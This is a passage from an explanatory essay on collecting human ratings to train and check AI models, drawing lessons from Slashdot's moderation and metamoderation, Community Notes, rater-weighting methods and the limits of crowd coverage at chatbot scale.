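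Scores built from pairwise votes measure only the gaps in quality between responses, so the winner of a comparison may be excellent or merely less bad than the loser. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as a measure of absolute value. Wang and colleagues included a "neither response is valid" option for pairs in which both responses were bad, but left those votes out of the training data.

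A plain choice also doesn't record how much better the winner was. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that raters often give this information in grades such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", and argues that most training methods use these grades in an improvised way.

Developers can also use pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, replaces each answer's score with a measure of how training has changed its probability. Suppose training has made the preferred answer three times as likely as before and the rejected answer a third as likely. The ratio of their probabilities has grown by a factor of 9, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. DPO multiplies this by a setting called β. If β is 0.5, the gap between the two scores is 1.1, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 75% of raters would choose the preferred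 answer. Training then adjusts the language model itself to make these predictions fit the votes better.

DPO is popular, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls it the foundation for modern preference alignment methods. It gives the same result as ordinary RLHF only under certain conditions, a limitation that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines.

### Training on thumbs

DPO learns from pairs of answers, so it can't use a thumbs-up on a single answer. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a method that can, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

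KTO begins with the same measure as DPO. Let *r* be the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become since training began, and let *z* be a reference point that estimates how far the model has drifted overall. The value of a thumbs-up answer is

1 / (1 + e^−β(*r* − *z*)).

For a thumbs-down answer, *r* and *z* swap places. If β is 0.5, *r* is 3 and *z* is 1, the value is 0.73 for a thumbs-up answer and 0.27 for a thumbs-down one. Training adjusts the model to raise these values by making liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. Indiscriminate changes to the model raise the values little, because *z* rises along with *r*.

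In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on OpenAssistant's data and kept only one answer for each prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The model's answers beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error are almost 4 points, so the two models did about equally well, which is impressive given how much less data the first one used.

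However, Ethayarajh and colleagues created the thumbs in these experiments from existing comparisons, labelling each winner good and each loser bad. The experiments show that training can work without pairs, but they don't test it on clicks from real users, who leave most answers unrated and rate the others for many different reasons.

KTO lets developers give more weight to the rarer kind of vote, which would help with a crowd like Slashdot's, where 79% of votes were positive. Answers with extreme values of *r* have little effect on training, which limits the damage from careless clicks but may also keep the model from learning from difficult, correct examples. Later methods have adjusted the reference point. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes one, BCO, that calculates it from both liked and disliked answers to make training more stable.

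The main information lost in a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote is how good or bad the answer was. If two answers both get a thumbs-up, nothing shows which was better. Finer scales also lose some of this information, though a two-point scale must lose more. When Wang and colleagues' raters gave two answers the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, they still had a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time.

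### What to leave behind

Wang and colleagues also compared ratings and pairs as training data, using the same prompts and answers for both. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two answers. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the one trained on plain pairwise choices scored 91.5. Giving stronger preferences more weight raised the pairwise score to 92.7, and combining ratings with weighted pairs produced a score of 93.7. The differences are small, so the choice between ratings and pairs matters less than one might expect. But their early attempts to convert ratings into pairs worked poorly, so developers should decide which format they want before collecting data.

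For someone training a model on the scores, Slashdot's biggest mistake would be the starting score, because it mixes a guess about the author with evidence about the text. It was useful on a web page because it put comments that were probably good above ones that were probably bad before anyone had voted. The limits of −1 and 5 are also fine for display, but they discard votes that a trainer would want to count.

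"Overrated" and "Underrated" should also go, since they make sense only to someone who can see the current score, and raters are better off not seeing what others thought. The other reasons are worth keeping, as long as each stays attached to its own vote. Raters also need a button for "fine as it is", which Slashdot never gave its moderators.

In the 2002 code, Slashdot's moderation log kept each vote with its original reason, including votes that the limits cancelled out. This makes the log a better starting point than the displayed scores for training a model on Slashdot's moderation. But moderators saw the commenters' names when they voted, and recalculating the scores cannot undo that.

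## Rating the raters

Slashdot's entry tests kept out spammers and brand-new accounts, but someone could pass all five and still vote badly. Metamoderation, in which other users judged the moderators' votes, was meant to deal with this.

### Ten votes at a time

Metamoderators had to be logged in, and according to Slashdot's help page their accounts had to be among the oldest 92.5% on the site. Matthies and Lehmann's *Hacker News vs. Slashdot* (2013) mistakenly gives the figure as the oldest 7.5%; 7.5% is the share of accounts that were too new. Their slides also mention a limit of one session a day. Users didn't have to win a lottery or save up points to take part.

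In 2001 a metamoderation session consisted of ten moderation votes, picked at random from the past few weeks. According to the on-screen instructions, quoted in the mailing-list post *Smalltalk & Squeak featured on Slashdot* (Michael, 2001), moderators "who are ranked poorly" would lose their access. For each vote, the metamoderator saw the comment and the moderator's reason, such as "Troll" or "Funny", and could click to see the surrounding discussion, then marked the vote fair or unfair or left it blank. A comment with several votes could appear several times, because metamoderators judged each vote separately.

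The verdicts could change the moderator's karma, and Slashdot hoped this would encourage good moderators and remove bad ones. Moderators who received enough "unfair" verdicts could fall below zero karma and lose their turns, while good moderators got points more often.

Open Source Development Network's *metamod.pl* (2001), the program that received the verdicts, saved each one to the database with a code meaning that it had "yet to be reconciled", and a background program dealt with it later. A programmer explains in a note that "consensus moderation" had made three older settings obsolete. One was called "m2_toomanyunfair", so the software had probably tried to spot bad metamoderators by counting how many unfair verdicts each gave. The new version relied on "long term analysis" instead, and each site running the software could have its own rules for it. Waiting for a consensus presumably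 kept one metamoderator with a grudge from doing a moderator much harm.

The same file contains a disabled routine that awarded karma to metamoderators. The chance of earning a point fell as a user's karma approached a ceiling. With a ceiling of 10, a user with a karma of 4 had a 60% chance. The note doesn't include the programmers' reason for dropping the routine, but it would also have rewarded people who clicked "fair" ten times without reading anything.

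Slashdot's FAQ from 2003 describes the extra starting point for high-karma users' comments as letting those users moderate themselves. Metamoderators couldn't judge this kind of upvote unfair, so from early 2003 the software removed the extra point once two moderators had voted the comment down.

### The verdicts in 2003

Lampe and Resnick's logs contain 1,576,937 metamoderation verdicts and 293,608 moderation votes, or about five verdicts per vote. The ratio is approximate because some verdicts must have been about votes cast before the study began. The verdicts came from 18,799 people, who gave a median of 25 each and a mean of 84, so a minority gave most of the verdicts. Slashdot could have votes checked an average of about five times because the checkers were volunteers, whereas a company that pays for each judgment would probably check only a sample.

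Metamoderators agreed with the moderator in 92% of their verdicts. The rate was 94% for upvotes but only 77% for downvotes.

In April 2003, Slashdot published its own figures to answer complaints about its editors. Metamoderators judged 83.6% of the editors' downvotes fair, against 79.1% of ordinary users' downvotes. For upvotes, both groups scored about 95%. The gap in downvotes doesn't prove that the editors had better judgment, because they also had easier cases. According to the FAQ, they used many of their votes on "crapfloods", in which one user posts dozens of junk comments that almost anyone would mark down. People who rate AI output can also look good because their cases are easy, so a company should compare their agreement rates only on the same answers or on equally difficult ones.

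Although 86% of moderators received at least one unfair verdict, that is weak evidence of bad moderation, because most received many verdicts. The median moderator cast seven votes and, at about five verdicts per vote, would have received about 37 verdicts. For 72% of moderators, more than five-sixths of the verdicts were fair. Lampe and Resnick found 453 "rebels", about 2% of the pool, whose votes drew more disagreement than agreement. Some of them had probably cast only one or two votes and been unlucky.

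### An unfair vote usually stood

An unfair verdict could cost the moderator karma, but the comment's score was corrected only if another moderator happened to vote the other way. Lampe and Resnick looked at votes that at least two-thirds of the metamoderators had judged unfair. Other moderators reversed 34% of the upvotes in this group and 40% of the downvotes, so most of the mistakes stayed in the scores.

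Moderators were least likely to reverse unfair downvotes on low-scoring comments, which needed it most. They reversed 57% of unfair downvotes that left a comment at 4, 37% of those that left it at 1, and 25% of those that left it at −1. Like any other reader, moderators could hide low-scoring comments, so fewer of them saw a comment as its score fell. They also reversed 35% of unfair downvotes on replies, compared with 44% on comments that started a thread.

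Matthies and Lehmann suggested making metamoderation more powerful. The obvious way would be to let a verdict of "unfair" cancel the vote, but the correction would have come too late for most readers. Half the comments on a typical story arrived within three hours, while metamoderators judged votes from the past few weeks.

The delay would matter much less to a company collecting ratings for training. It could spend a month gathering ratings, let metamoderators check them, and remove the bad ones before training began. Metamoderation might work better for training an AI model than it did for Slashdot, provided the company stored each rating separately and the metamoderators' verdicts were reliable.

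### What the 92% means

A metamoderator who clicked "fair" on everything would agree with moderators 100% of the time, so high agreement is weak evidence of careful checking. The lower figure for downvotes suggests that many metamoderators did read what they were judging. Other moderators also reversed votes that metamoderators judged unfair more often than votes they judged fair. These reversals usually came before the metamoderators' judgments, so the two groups were noticing some of the same mistakes.

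But the metamoderators saw the original vote before they judged it. People more readily accept "Insightful" as a fair description than choose it themselves, and the help page told metamoderators to overlook small differences. The 92% therefore probably overstates how often two moderators would have cast the same vote independently.

The metamoderators also came from the same community as the moderators. If most of Slashdot's users disliked a company, a downvote on a comment defending it might seem fair to both groups. High agreement therefore shows that moderators mostly followed the community's norms, not that the comments they promoted were true. Lampe and Resnick proposed a better test, in which a random sample of users would say what score each comment *should* have. That would keep the original vote from influencing them, but it wouldn't correct for a prejudice that most users share.

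Favouritism between friends is a different problem from shared prejudice, and Slashdot's size made it less likely. In *Feedback should be positive only*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, tialaramex (2010) called metamoderation "pretty effective" but thought LWN was too small to try it. The group must be large enough that a randomly chosen judge is unlikely to know the people being judged. A few dozen contractors rating the same chatbot might be too few.

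### A different question from 2008

In September 2008 Slashdot began asking metamoderators to give a plus or a minus to the comment itself instead of judging the moderator's vote. SourceForge's *Change in metamoderation feels confusing* (2008) is a bug report from a user who had misunderstood the new buttons and used them to agree or disagree with the original moderation, which the screen presumably still showed.

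Another user complained on SourceForge that this was just "an additional moderation pass" and pointed out that the two layers could now disagree without anyone being wrong. If a comment was off-topic but useful, the moderator could correctly mark it down and the metamoderator could correctly give it a plus.

The complaint is reasonable, but asking a second person to rate the comment could give better evidence than asking them to judge the first person's rating. The software could then count how often each moderator's votes matched other people's. This works only if the second person can't see the first vote and both people answer the same question. Slashdot's new version seems to have met neither condition.

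It is hard to tell what Slashdot runs today. Its help page still describes fair and unfair verdicts, and the site doesn't seem to have published an account of the current system. In March 2025, in the comments under Slashdot's *Meta Plans To Test and Tinker With X's Community Notes Algorithm*, one user said that moderators routinely buried unpopular opinions, and suggested letting people rate the moderators' ratings. Another replied that Slashdot already had metamoderation, but that it wasn't working because so many people moderated "by mood affiliation". A third understood that it affected how often people got points, so nobody would see it working. These are only users' impressions, but metamoderation can't be very prominent if a moderator proposes it as a new idea.

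### Rewarding agreement

AI developers have differed on whether to select raters by how well they agree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two well-known projects from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI filtered their workers partly by agreement. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic banned a few very poor raters but otherwise chose people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They hoped a large, diverse dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with more checking.

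Platforms can also check whether raters are consistent with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, because a person can be consistently wrong, but filtering raters this way would change much of what a model learned about harm.

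Raters may also change their behaviour once agreement has consequences. In September 2022, X's Community Notes introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rose when a contributor's rating matched the final verdict on a note and fell when it didn't. New contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. This resembles metamoderation, except that software checks each rating against the final verdict instead of a person reviewing it.

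*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change. The correlation between a person's rating of a note and how closely the note's viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters with minority viewpoints also moved away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

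They explain this with a simple model, in which a rating is a weighted average of the rater's own opinion and the consensus the rater expects. Suppose a rater thinks a note deserves 0.2 out of 1 but expects a consensus of 0.8. If the two have equal weight, the rater reports 0.5. With enough honest ratings, the software could work out how helpful each note was, but it can't once raters shift their ratings towards the consensus they expect.

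The evidence is observational, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, so Rating Impact may not have caused all of the change. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from people who want to keep their privileges. Slashdot's moderators had a similar reason to avoid unpopular votes, although the 2003 logs can't show whether they did.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable they are instead. Their software first predicts each rating from the overall average, the rater's usual generosity, the note's general helpfulness, and how well the note's viewpoint suits the rater. It then weights each rater by 1 divided by the average squared difference between their actual and predicted ratings. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.1 gets sixteen times the weight of one whose ratings differ by 0.4. Someone who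 often disagrees with the majority can keep full influence if they disagree predictably.

On later Community Notes data, this reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%, and the median error by 28%. But predicting ratings is different from identifying accurate notes. A rater who always votes along party lines is very predictable. And if nearly everyone is too impressed by a confident tone, the software will record confident notes as more helpful.

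### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an influential method for weighting raters, designed to combine several doctors' assessments of the same patients when nobody knew the correct answers. The method starts with the majority's answer to each question and scores every rater against it. It then gives the better raters more weight, works out the answers again, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The full method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each kind of answer, so it can allow for a rater who misses harmful outputs but rarely raises a false alarm. A simpler version gives each rater a single accuracy score.

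Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each label the same 100 chatbot answers as harmful or harmless. Ann and Ben agree on 58, Ann and Cara agree on 58, and Ben and Cara agree on 52. If Ann is right with probability *a* and Ben with probability *b*, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that they agree is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Without an answer key, we can work out that the counts fit if Ann is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Ann and Ben would then agree 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 of the time, and Ben and Cara 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

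Suppose Ann calls an answer harmful, and Ben and Cara call it harmless. If harmful and harmless answers are equally common, Ann's label makes the odds of harm 9 to 1. Ben's and Cara's labels each multiply the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The final odds are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, an 80% chance that the answer is harmful. A majority vote would have resulted in a harmless label. Slashdot could reward or exclude a moderator, but it never gave one moderator's vote more weight than another's.

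The counts in this example also fit if Ann is right only 10% of the time and the others 40%. The software is designed to rule this out, on the assumption that raters are generally right more often than wrong. That assumption fails when most of them share an error.

The assumption that raters make mistakes independently can do even more damage. Suppose Ben and Cara both judge by tone and call almost any polite answer harmless. They agree with each other on 90 of 100 answers, and each agrees with Ann on 55. The simple version of the method estimates that Ben and Cara are about 95% accurate and Ann is 56% accurate. But we would see the same counts if Ann were right every time and Ben and Cara were each right on 55, in which case the software would give the least weight to the only rater who read the answers properly.

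### Paying raters to predict each other

Peer prediction is meant to reward raters for honesty when nobody can check their answers. Paul Resnick, who studied Slashdot's logs with Lampe, helped develop it. The software uses one rater's report to forecast another's, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers contain a mistake, and each rater flags 80% of those answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A second rater then has a 64% chance of flagging an answer if the first rater flagged it, and a 16% chance if the first rater let it pass. Suppose the system uses these percentages to forecast the second rater's response, and pays the first rater 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. A rater who has noticed a mistake can expect about 0.77 for flagging it and 0.54 for letting it pass, as long as the other raters are honest.

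But raters who pass everything without reading always agree with each other, and under these rules they earn 0.97 each time, while honest raters average about 0.84. Some later versions fix this by subtracting the agreement two raters would show on unrelated answers, so giving the same response every time earns nothing.

This doesn't help an expert who notices a mistake that only one rater in ten would catch. In the example, the expert can expect 0.62 for flagging it and 0.91 for keeping quiet, so the scheme discourages raters from reporting the errors that most people miss.

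### Questions with known answers

A company can check its raters without relying on other raters' opinions by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows, often called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a test in which 90 raters each did nine tasks comparing two AI answers, including two golden questions. For half the raters the golden questions were real comparisons, and for the others they were "instructed" ones, presumably the kind that tells people which option to pick. The real comparisons were better at identifying careful raters, which makes sense because a person can follow an instruction without being good at judging answers.

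With only two golden questions, someone who guesses between two options has a one in four chance of getting both right. With ten questions, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in a thousand.

The origin of the "known" answers is a bigger concern. The researchers used a reward model to choose the real golden questions, keeping only pairs where it gave one answer a more than 99.99% chance of being the one people would prefer. If the people whose ratings trained that model shared a mistake, the model could reproduce it with the same confidence, and the golden questions would then screen out raters who knew better. The other seven tasks were also easy, because the researchers used only pairs where a reward model gave one answer at least a 90% chance of being preferred. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well golden questions identify good raters on difficult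 comparisons.

The company can catch an error that most raters share only if the answer key comes from outside the crowd. A specialist can supply the key, or the company can take an answer it has checked, change a date or a drug dose, and ask raters to choose between the two versions. It then knows which version is worse, whatever most people believe. This method tests only whether raters notice the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. The altered answers also have to look as natural as the real ones, or raters will learn to recognise the test.

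## How much a crowd can cover

Planted errors and second opinions use up ratings, and Slashdot didn't have enough ratings for the comments themselves. In the two months of 2003 that Lampe and Resnick studied, moderators cast 0.6 votes per comment, and only 28% of comments received any vote.

Slashdot's moderation coped well enough with the volume of comments, but a crowd rating AI output would face far more text. It therefore makes sense to look first at which comments Slashdot's moderators missed.

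### Where Slashdot's votes went

The votes could have covered 60% of the comments if each vote had gone to a different comment, but moderators chose what to vote on and often chose the same comments. Of the comments that received a vote, 52% received more than one, and one received 51 votes, so about 15% of all comments received nearly 80% of the votes.

Low coverage was partly intended. A few days after appointing his 400 moderators in 1999, CmdrTaco reported that they were rating 10% to 20% of comments, down from 30%, presumably because the excitement had worn off. He thought the lower share was much closer to right. The site needed votes to pick out the best and worst comments, and an average comment could stay at its starting score without much harm.

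By that standard 28% was plenty, but the votes depended heavily on where and when a comment appeared. The waiting times in this table come from Lampe and Resnick's logs and include only comments that eventually got a vote.

| Comments | Received a vote | Median wait for the first vote |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of a discussion | 59% | 22 minutes |
| Middle three-fifths | 25% | 79 minutes |
| Last fifth | 7% | 288 minutes |
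| Started a thread | 48% | 46 minutes |
| Replied to another comment | 22% | 120 minutes |

Late comments may deserve fewer votes, since other people have often made the good points already. Lampe and Resnick therefore compared waiting times only among comments that some moderator thought worth a vote, where differences in quality should matter less. The late ones still waited thirteen times as long as the early ones, probably because few moderators were still reading.

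In a regression that held the comment's length, its author's karma and several other factors constant, an early comment's odds of getting a vote were 3.8 times those of a comment in the middle, and a late comment's odds were a fifth of those in the middle. One extra point of starting score raised the odds by only 4%. Arriving early helped a comment get noticed on Slashdot much more than its author's good reputation did.

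They write, in both the text and a table caption, that comments with higher starting scores got their first vote sooner. The numbers in that table show the opposite. The median wait for a first vote was 37 minutes for comments that started at −1, 45 for those at 0, 86 for those at 1, and 108 for those at 2.

The table is probably right and the text wrong. Most comments started at 1, and the median wait for all rated comments was 83 minutes. That is much closer to the 86 minutes the table gives for comments that started at 1 than to the 45 they would have if the rows were printed in reverse order. So comments that started at −1 were much less likely to get a vote (9%, against 30% for those that started at 2), but the votes they did get came quickly. Perhaps moderators noticed the few surprisingly good ones at once, or were quick to vote on low-scoring comments that appeared early. This removes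 one of Lampe and Resnick's arguments that moderators neglected low-scoring comments, though the low rate at which moderators reversed unfair downvotes on those comments still supports the claim.

### A smaller site

A small site might cover its comments better because a moderator can read a whole discussion. *Barrapunto vs. Slashdot* (Navarro and Simon, 2008) compared Slashdot's 2003 figures with two months of activity on Barrapunto, its Spanish sister site. A typical story had 21 comments on Barrapunto and 257 on Slashdot. Barrapunto had far fewer moderators, 599 compared with 24,069, but moderators made up about 2% of registered users on both sites.

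Barrapunto's moderators rated 18% of comments, which Navarro and Simon thought was too few. Slashdot's moderators rated 28%. Navarro and Simon also concluded that Barrapunto's moderators were more active, with 8.8 votes each compared with 7 on Slashdot, but they compared Barrapunto's average with Slashdot's median. Slashdot's average was 13, so its moderators cast more votes per person, which may partly explain its better coverage.

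The data come from different years, and two sites are too few to establish a rule. Readers of a 21-comment discussion also need scores less, since they can read all of it. Still, volunteers might not rate most of the items, even when there are few.

### Votes that came too late

Half of the rated comments on Slashdot took more than 83 minutes to receive their first vote, while the typical story received half its comments within 174 minutes and 90% within about eighteen hours.

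Good comments took especially long to rise. Those that reached a score of 4 took a median of 148 minutes, and more than 40% got there after the typical discussion was half over. Moderators dealt with bad comments faster. Half of those they pushed down to 0 or below got there within 28 minutes. The difference is mostly because a comment that starts at 1 needs three upvotes to reach 4 but only one downvote to reach 0.

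Lampe and Resnick didn't know when people read the comments, so they used the pace of posting as a stand-in. Many people read without posting, and those who came the next morning would have found most of the sorting done.

A chatbot's user reads the answer within seconds, so a crowd can't filter it first unless the company holds it back. Votes on an ordinary chatbot answer can therefore only help later users. Crowds have a better chance of filtering output that can wait, such as a report due next week or a note that a website hasn't published yet.

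### Three billion moderators

Slashdot's 24,069 moderators cast an average of 12.2 votes each in 61 days, or 0.2 votes a day. To match Slashdot's 0.6 votes per comment on a billion AI outputs a day, a company would need 600 million votes a day, which would take three billion moderators voting at the same rate.

A billion answers a day is a low figure for the most popular chatbot. By mid-2025, over 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them sends as many messages as the weekly users of 2025 did, ChatGPT now writes about 3.6 billion answers a day. Matching Slashdot's level of coverage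 would take almost 11 billion moderators, more than the world's population.

The real number of answers may well be higher. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

These totals are unrealistically large partly because Slashdot asked so little of each person. A paid worker who rated one answer a minute for eight hours would cast 480 votes a day, so 1.25 million workers could supply the 600 million votes. That is possible, but no company would pay for it, and a minute isn't long enough to check a medical answer or a page of code.

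Slashdot's level of participation is a more realistic assumption. If 2% of a billion users moderated and each cast an average of 0.2 votes a day, they would cast four million votes a day, or about one for every 900 of ChatGPT's answers.

Thumbs-up buttons only partly solve this problem. Every user can rate answers, so the number of potential raters grows with the number of answers. If users rated a tenth of the answers they read, the company would get 360 million ratings a day, but the unrated answers would include those whose mistakes the user didn't notice.

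### Training on a sample

In training, a reward model learns from a sample of rated outputs and scores the rest, so people don't have to vote on every one. All the ratings from OpenAssistant's volunteers would cover only about one in 8,000 of the answers ChatGPT writes in a day, but developers have trained useful small models on the project's data.

The accuracy of an estimate from a sample depends much more on the sample's size than on its share of the total. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are bad, a random sample of about 3,500 will measure that rate to within one percentage point 95% of the time, whether the chatbot wrote a million answers that day or a billion.

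Training a reward model is harder than measuring an average, because the model must score answers unlike any in its training data. If the sample contains ten thousand cooking questions and two about drug interactions, the model will learn almost nothing about drug interactions but will still score answers about them. Developers therefore have to collect ratings for the different kinds of output, which is much more manageable than collecting them for every output.

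Incomplete coverage is still a problem for some kinds of review. A sample can be enough to learn what kinds of mistakes the model makes, but catching every bad answer requires rating every answer, because a good sample of the others doesn't help someone who received a bad answer that nobody checked.

### How many ratings it takes to find a failure

The required sample depends on how rare the failure is. If a fraction *p* of outputs contain it, the chance that one randomly chosen output is free of it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* of them are all free of it is

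(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to equal 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one answer out of 10,000. Raters would need to check about 30,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a case. Slashdot's moderators cast that many votes in about six days, so a crowd of ordinary size could do it. For a failure that occurs once in a million answers, raters would need to check about three million. If the chatbot gave a billion answers a day, that rarer failure would still happen a thousand times a day.

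The formula assumes that raters recognise the failure when they see it. If they notice only one dangerous dose in three, they need 90,000 answers instead of 30,000. Raters will also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 1% of good answers, they would flag about 300 in a sample of 30,000, along with the three or so answers that are really dangerous. Someone then has to recheck the flagged answers, though this is a small job compared with the first round.

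It also assumes a random sample, which rules out votes from people who chose what to rate, however many there are.

Raters can read far fewer answers if they know where to look. If the dangerous doses occur only in answers about medicines, and those make up 1% of all answers, then one medicine answer in 100 contains a dangerous dose. Raters who look only at medicine answers need about 300 of them, but somebody has to suspect medicines first.

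### AI drafts waiting for votes

Since February 2026, X has run Collaborative Notes, in which the language model Grok drafts a note on a post that may be misleading, volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed all of these notes up to 5 May. They counted 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, and 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

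X already limits how many of Grok's drafts reach raters. Grok starts a draft only when an experienced note writer flags a post, and automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam or seem inaccurate. The scoring software needs at least five ratings to run, and as with other Community Notes, raters with differing viewpoints must find a note helpful before X shows it.

Each version received an average of about 11 ratings or suggestions, but as on Slashdot, they were spread very unevenly. The median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions. Five people rating the same version would just meet the minimum for a score, but if they were split between two versions, X could score neither.

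Notes written by people had a median of 23 raters, and notes that AI programs wrote without the rounds of revision had 12. The success rates also differed:

| Type of note | Median raters | Reached "helpful" status |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 5 | 1.8% |
| Written by AI alone | 12 | 14.1% |
| Written by people alone | 23 | 9.0% |

De and colleagues call the lack of ratings a key bottleneck. It can't be the whole explanation, because the AI-only notes had about half as many raters as the human ones and still succeeded more often. The collaborative notes may have dealt with harder or more obscure posts, since 76.5% of those posts had no other note. The best argument for keeping collaborative notes is that when X did publish one, the post usually had no other helpful note.

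Notes improved with repeated revision but lost most of their original raters. The final versions scored higher than the first ones, and notes that went through seven or more versions improved more than those with only two or three. X treats each accepted revision as a new note. Of the people who rated a first version, 40.9% also rated the second, and only 21.7% rated the fifth.

The shortage even limited the research. The totals imply about 8,500 revisions, but De and colleagues could use only 285 to study which suggestions had helped, because each revision had to have adopted a suggestion and have scores from both before and after.

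One proposal is to carry ratings forward to each new version, using the people who return as a guide. Say 20 people rate the first version and eight come back, raising their ratings by an average of 0.2 points. The software could then assume that the other 12 would have raised theirs by a similar amount. This would save a lot of votes, but the people who return may be the ones whose suggestions Grok adopted, and they are probably easier to please than the rest.

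They would also make the task easier by not expecting raters to write suggestions, and would encourage newer raters to join. Veterans now do most of the work. People who rated collaborative notes had given an average of 936 ratings in all, and 83.3% of them had already earned the right to write notes. People who rated other notes had given an average of 252 ratings.

AI developers face the same problem when they replace a model. They can still use ratings of the old model's answers to help train the new one, but those ratings don't show what mistakes the new model makes, so the review has to start again.

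### Sending votes where they matter

A company can get more from its raters by having them vote on the outputs it is least sure about. If a rater is right 80% of the time and the company's software gives an answer a 50% chance of being harmful, the rater's verdict moves that chance to 80% or 20%, which will often settle what to do with the answer. If the software had started at 1%, a verdict of "harmful" would raise the chance only to about 4%, so the vote would rarely change the decision.

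This works only if the software's confidence estimates are reliable. If it gives a dangerous kind of answer a 1% chance of harm, no rater will see one. Some of the votes should therefore go to answers chosen at random, including ones the software is confident about. Most of those votes will seem wasted, but they are the only way to find out how often the software is confident but wrong.

Lampe and Resnick's special view for moderators was a simpler kind of routing. It would flag new comments and those with recent votes, and keep showing them even if they scored below the moderator's threshold. They expected this to help comments reach their final scores much faster. They also considered giving early votes more weight, but this would have given the first few moderators more power and produced more mistakes for others to correct.

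The extra reading from flags seems manageable for Slashdot. If three moderators had to look at every comment, each of Slashdot's moderators would have had to read about one flagged comment a day. At a billion AI outputs a day, the same rule would require three billion people, each reading one output a day. Flags are a good remedy when moderators overlook comments they had time to read, which seems to have been Slashdot's problem, but they don't give moderators more time.

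Slashdot's uneven coverage also had a benefit that a chatbot company can't easily copy. Early comments that started threads were probably the most widely read, so a vote on one of them helped many people. The nearest equivalent for private chatbot answers is to group similar questions and rate a few answers from each group, starting with the largest or most dangerous groups. If 50,000 people ask how to treat a burn, a mistake in one answer is a good reason to check the others.

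### Limiting what comes in

When raters can't keep up, a site can also accept less material. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, tried this in October 2026, when it announced a limit of two new papers a month for each submitter (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because of AI tools, and the latest month had brought almost 9,000 support tickets.

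Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. Volunteer moderation, including Slashdot's scheme in 1999, relied on writing being slow.

The cap hasn't visibly reduced total submissions so far. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of about 3% over the previous two years. One month is very little evidence, and submissions might have risen even faster without the cap.

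The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that members of a large collaboration can easily get around the limit by taking turns submitting papers, since it applies only to the person who submits. A per-account cap on AI output would have a similar weakness, since one person can open several accounts.

Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. That seems right, because under such a limit a careful author's third paper fares worse than a careless author's first.

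A chatbot company can't cap its output to protect its raters, because it sells answers. Caps make more sense where AI output enters a shared space that volunteers look after. X requires an experienced writer to flag a post before Grok drafts a note. This is better than a flat quota, because Grok drafts a note only when somebody thinks one is needed. X could also release only as many drafts as its raters have recently managed to score.

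### Letting AI models rate

Only AI models can rate output as fast as other AI models produce it. They can rate every output before anyone reads it, which would solve the problems of coverage and delay if their judgment were good enough.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

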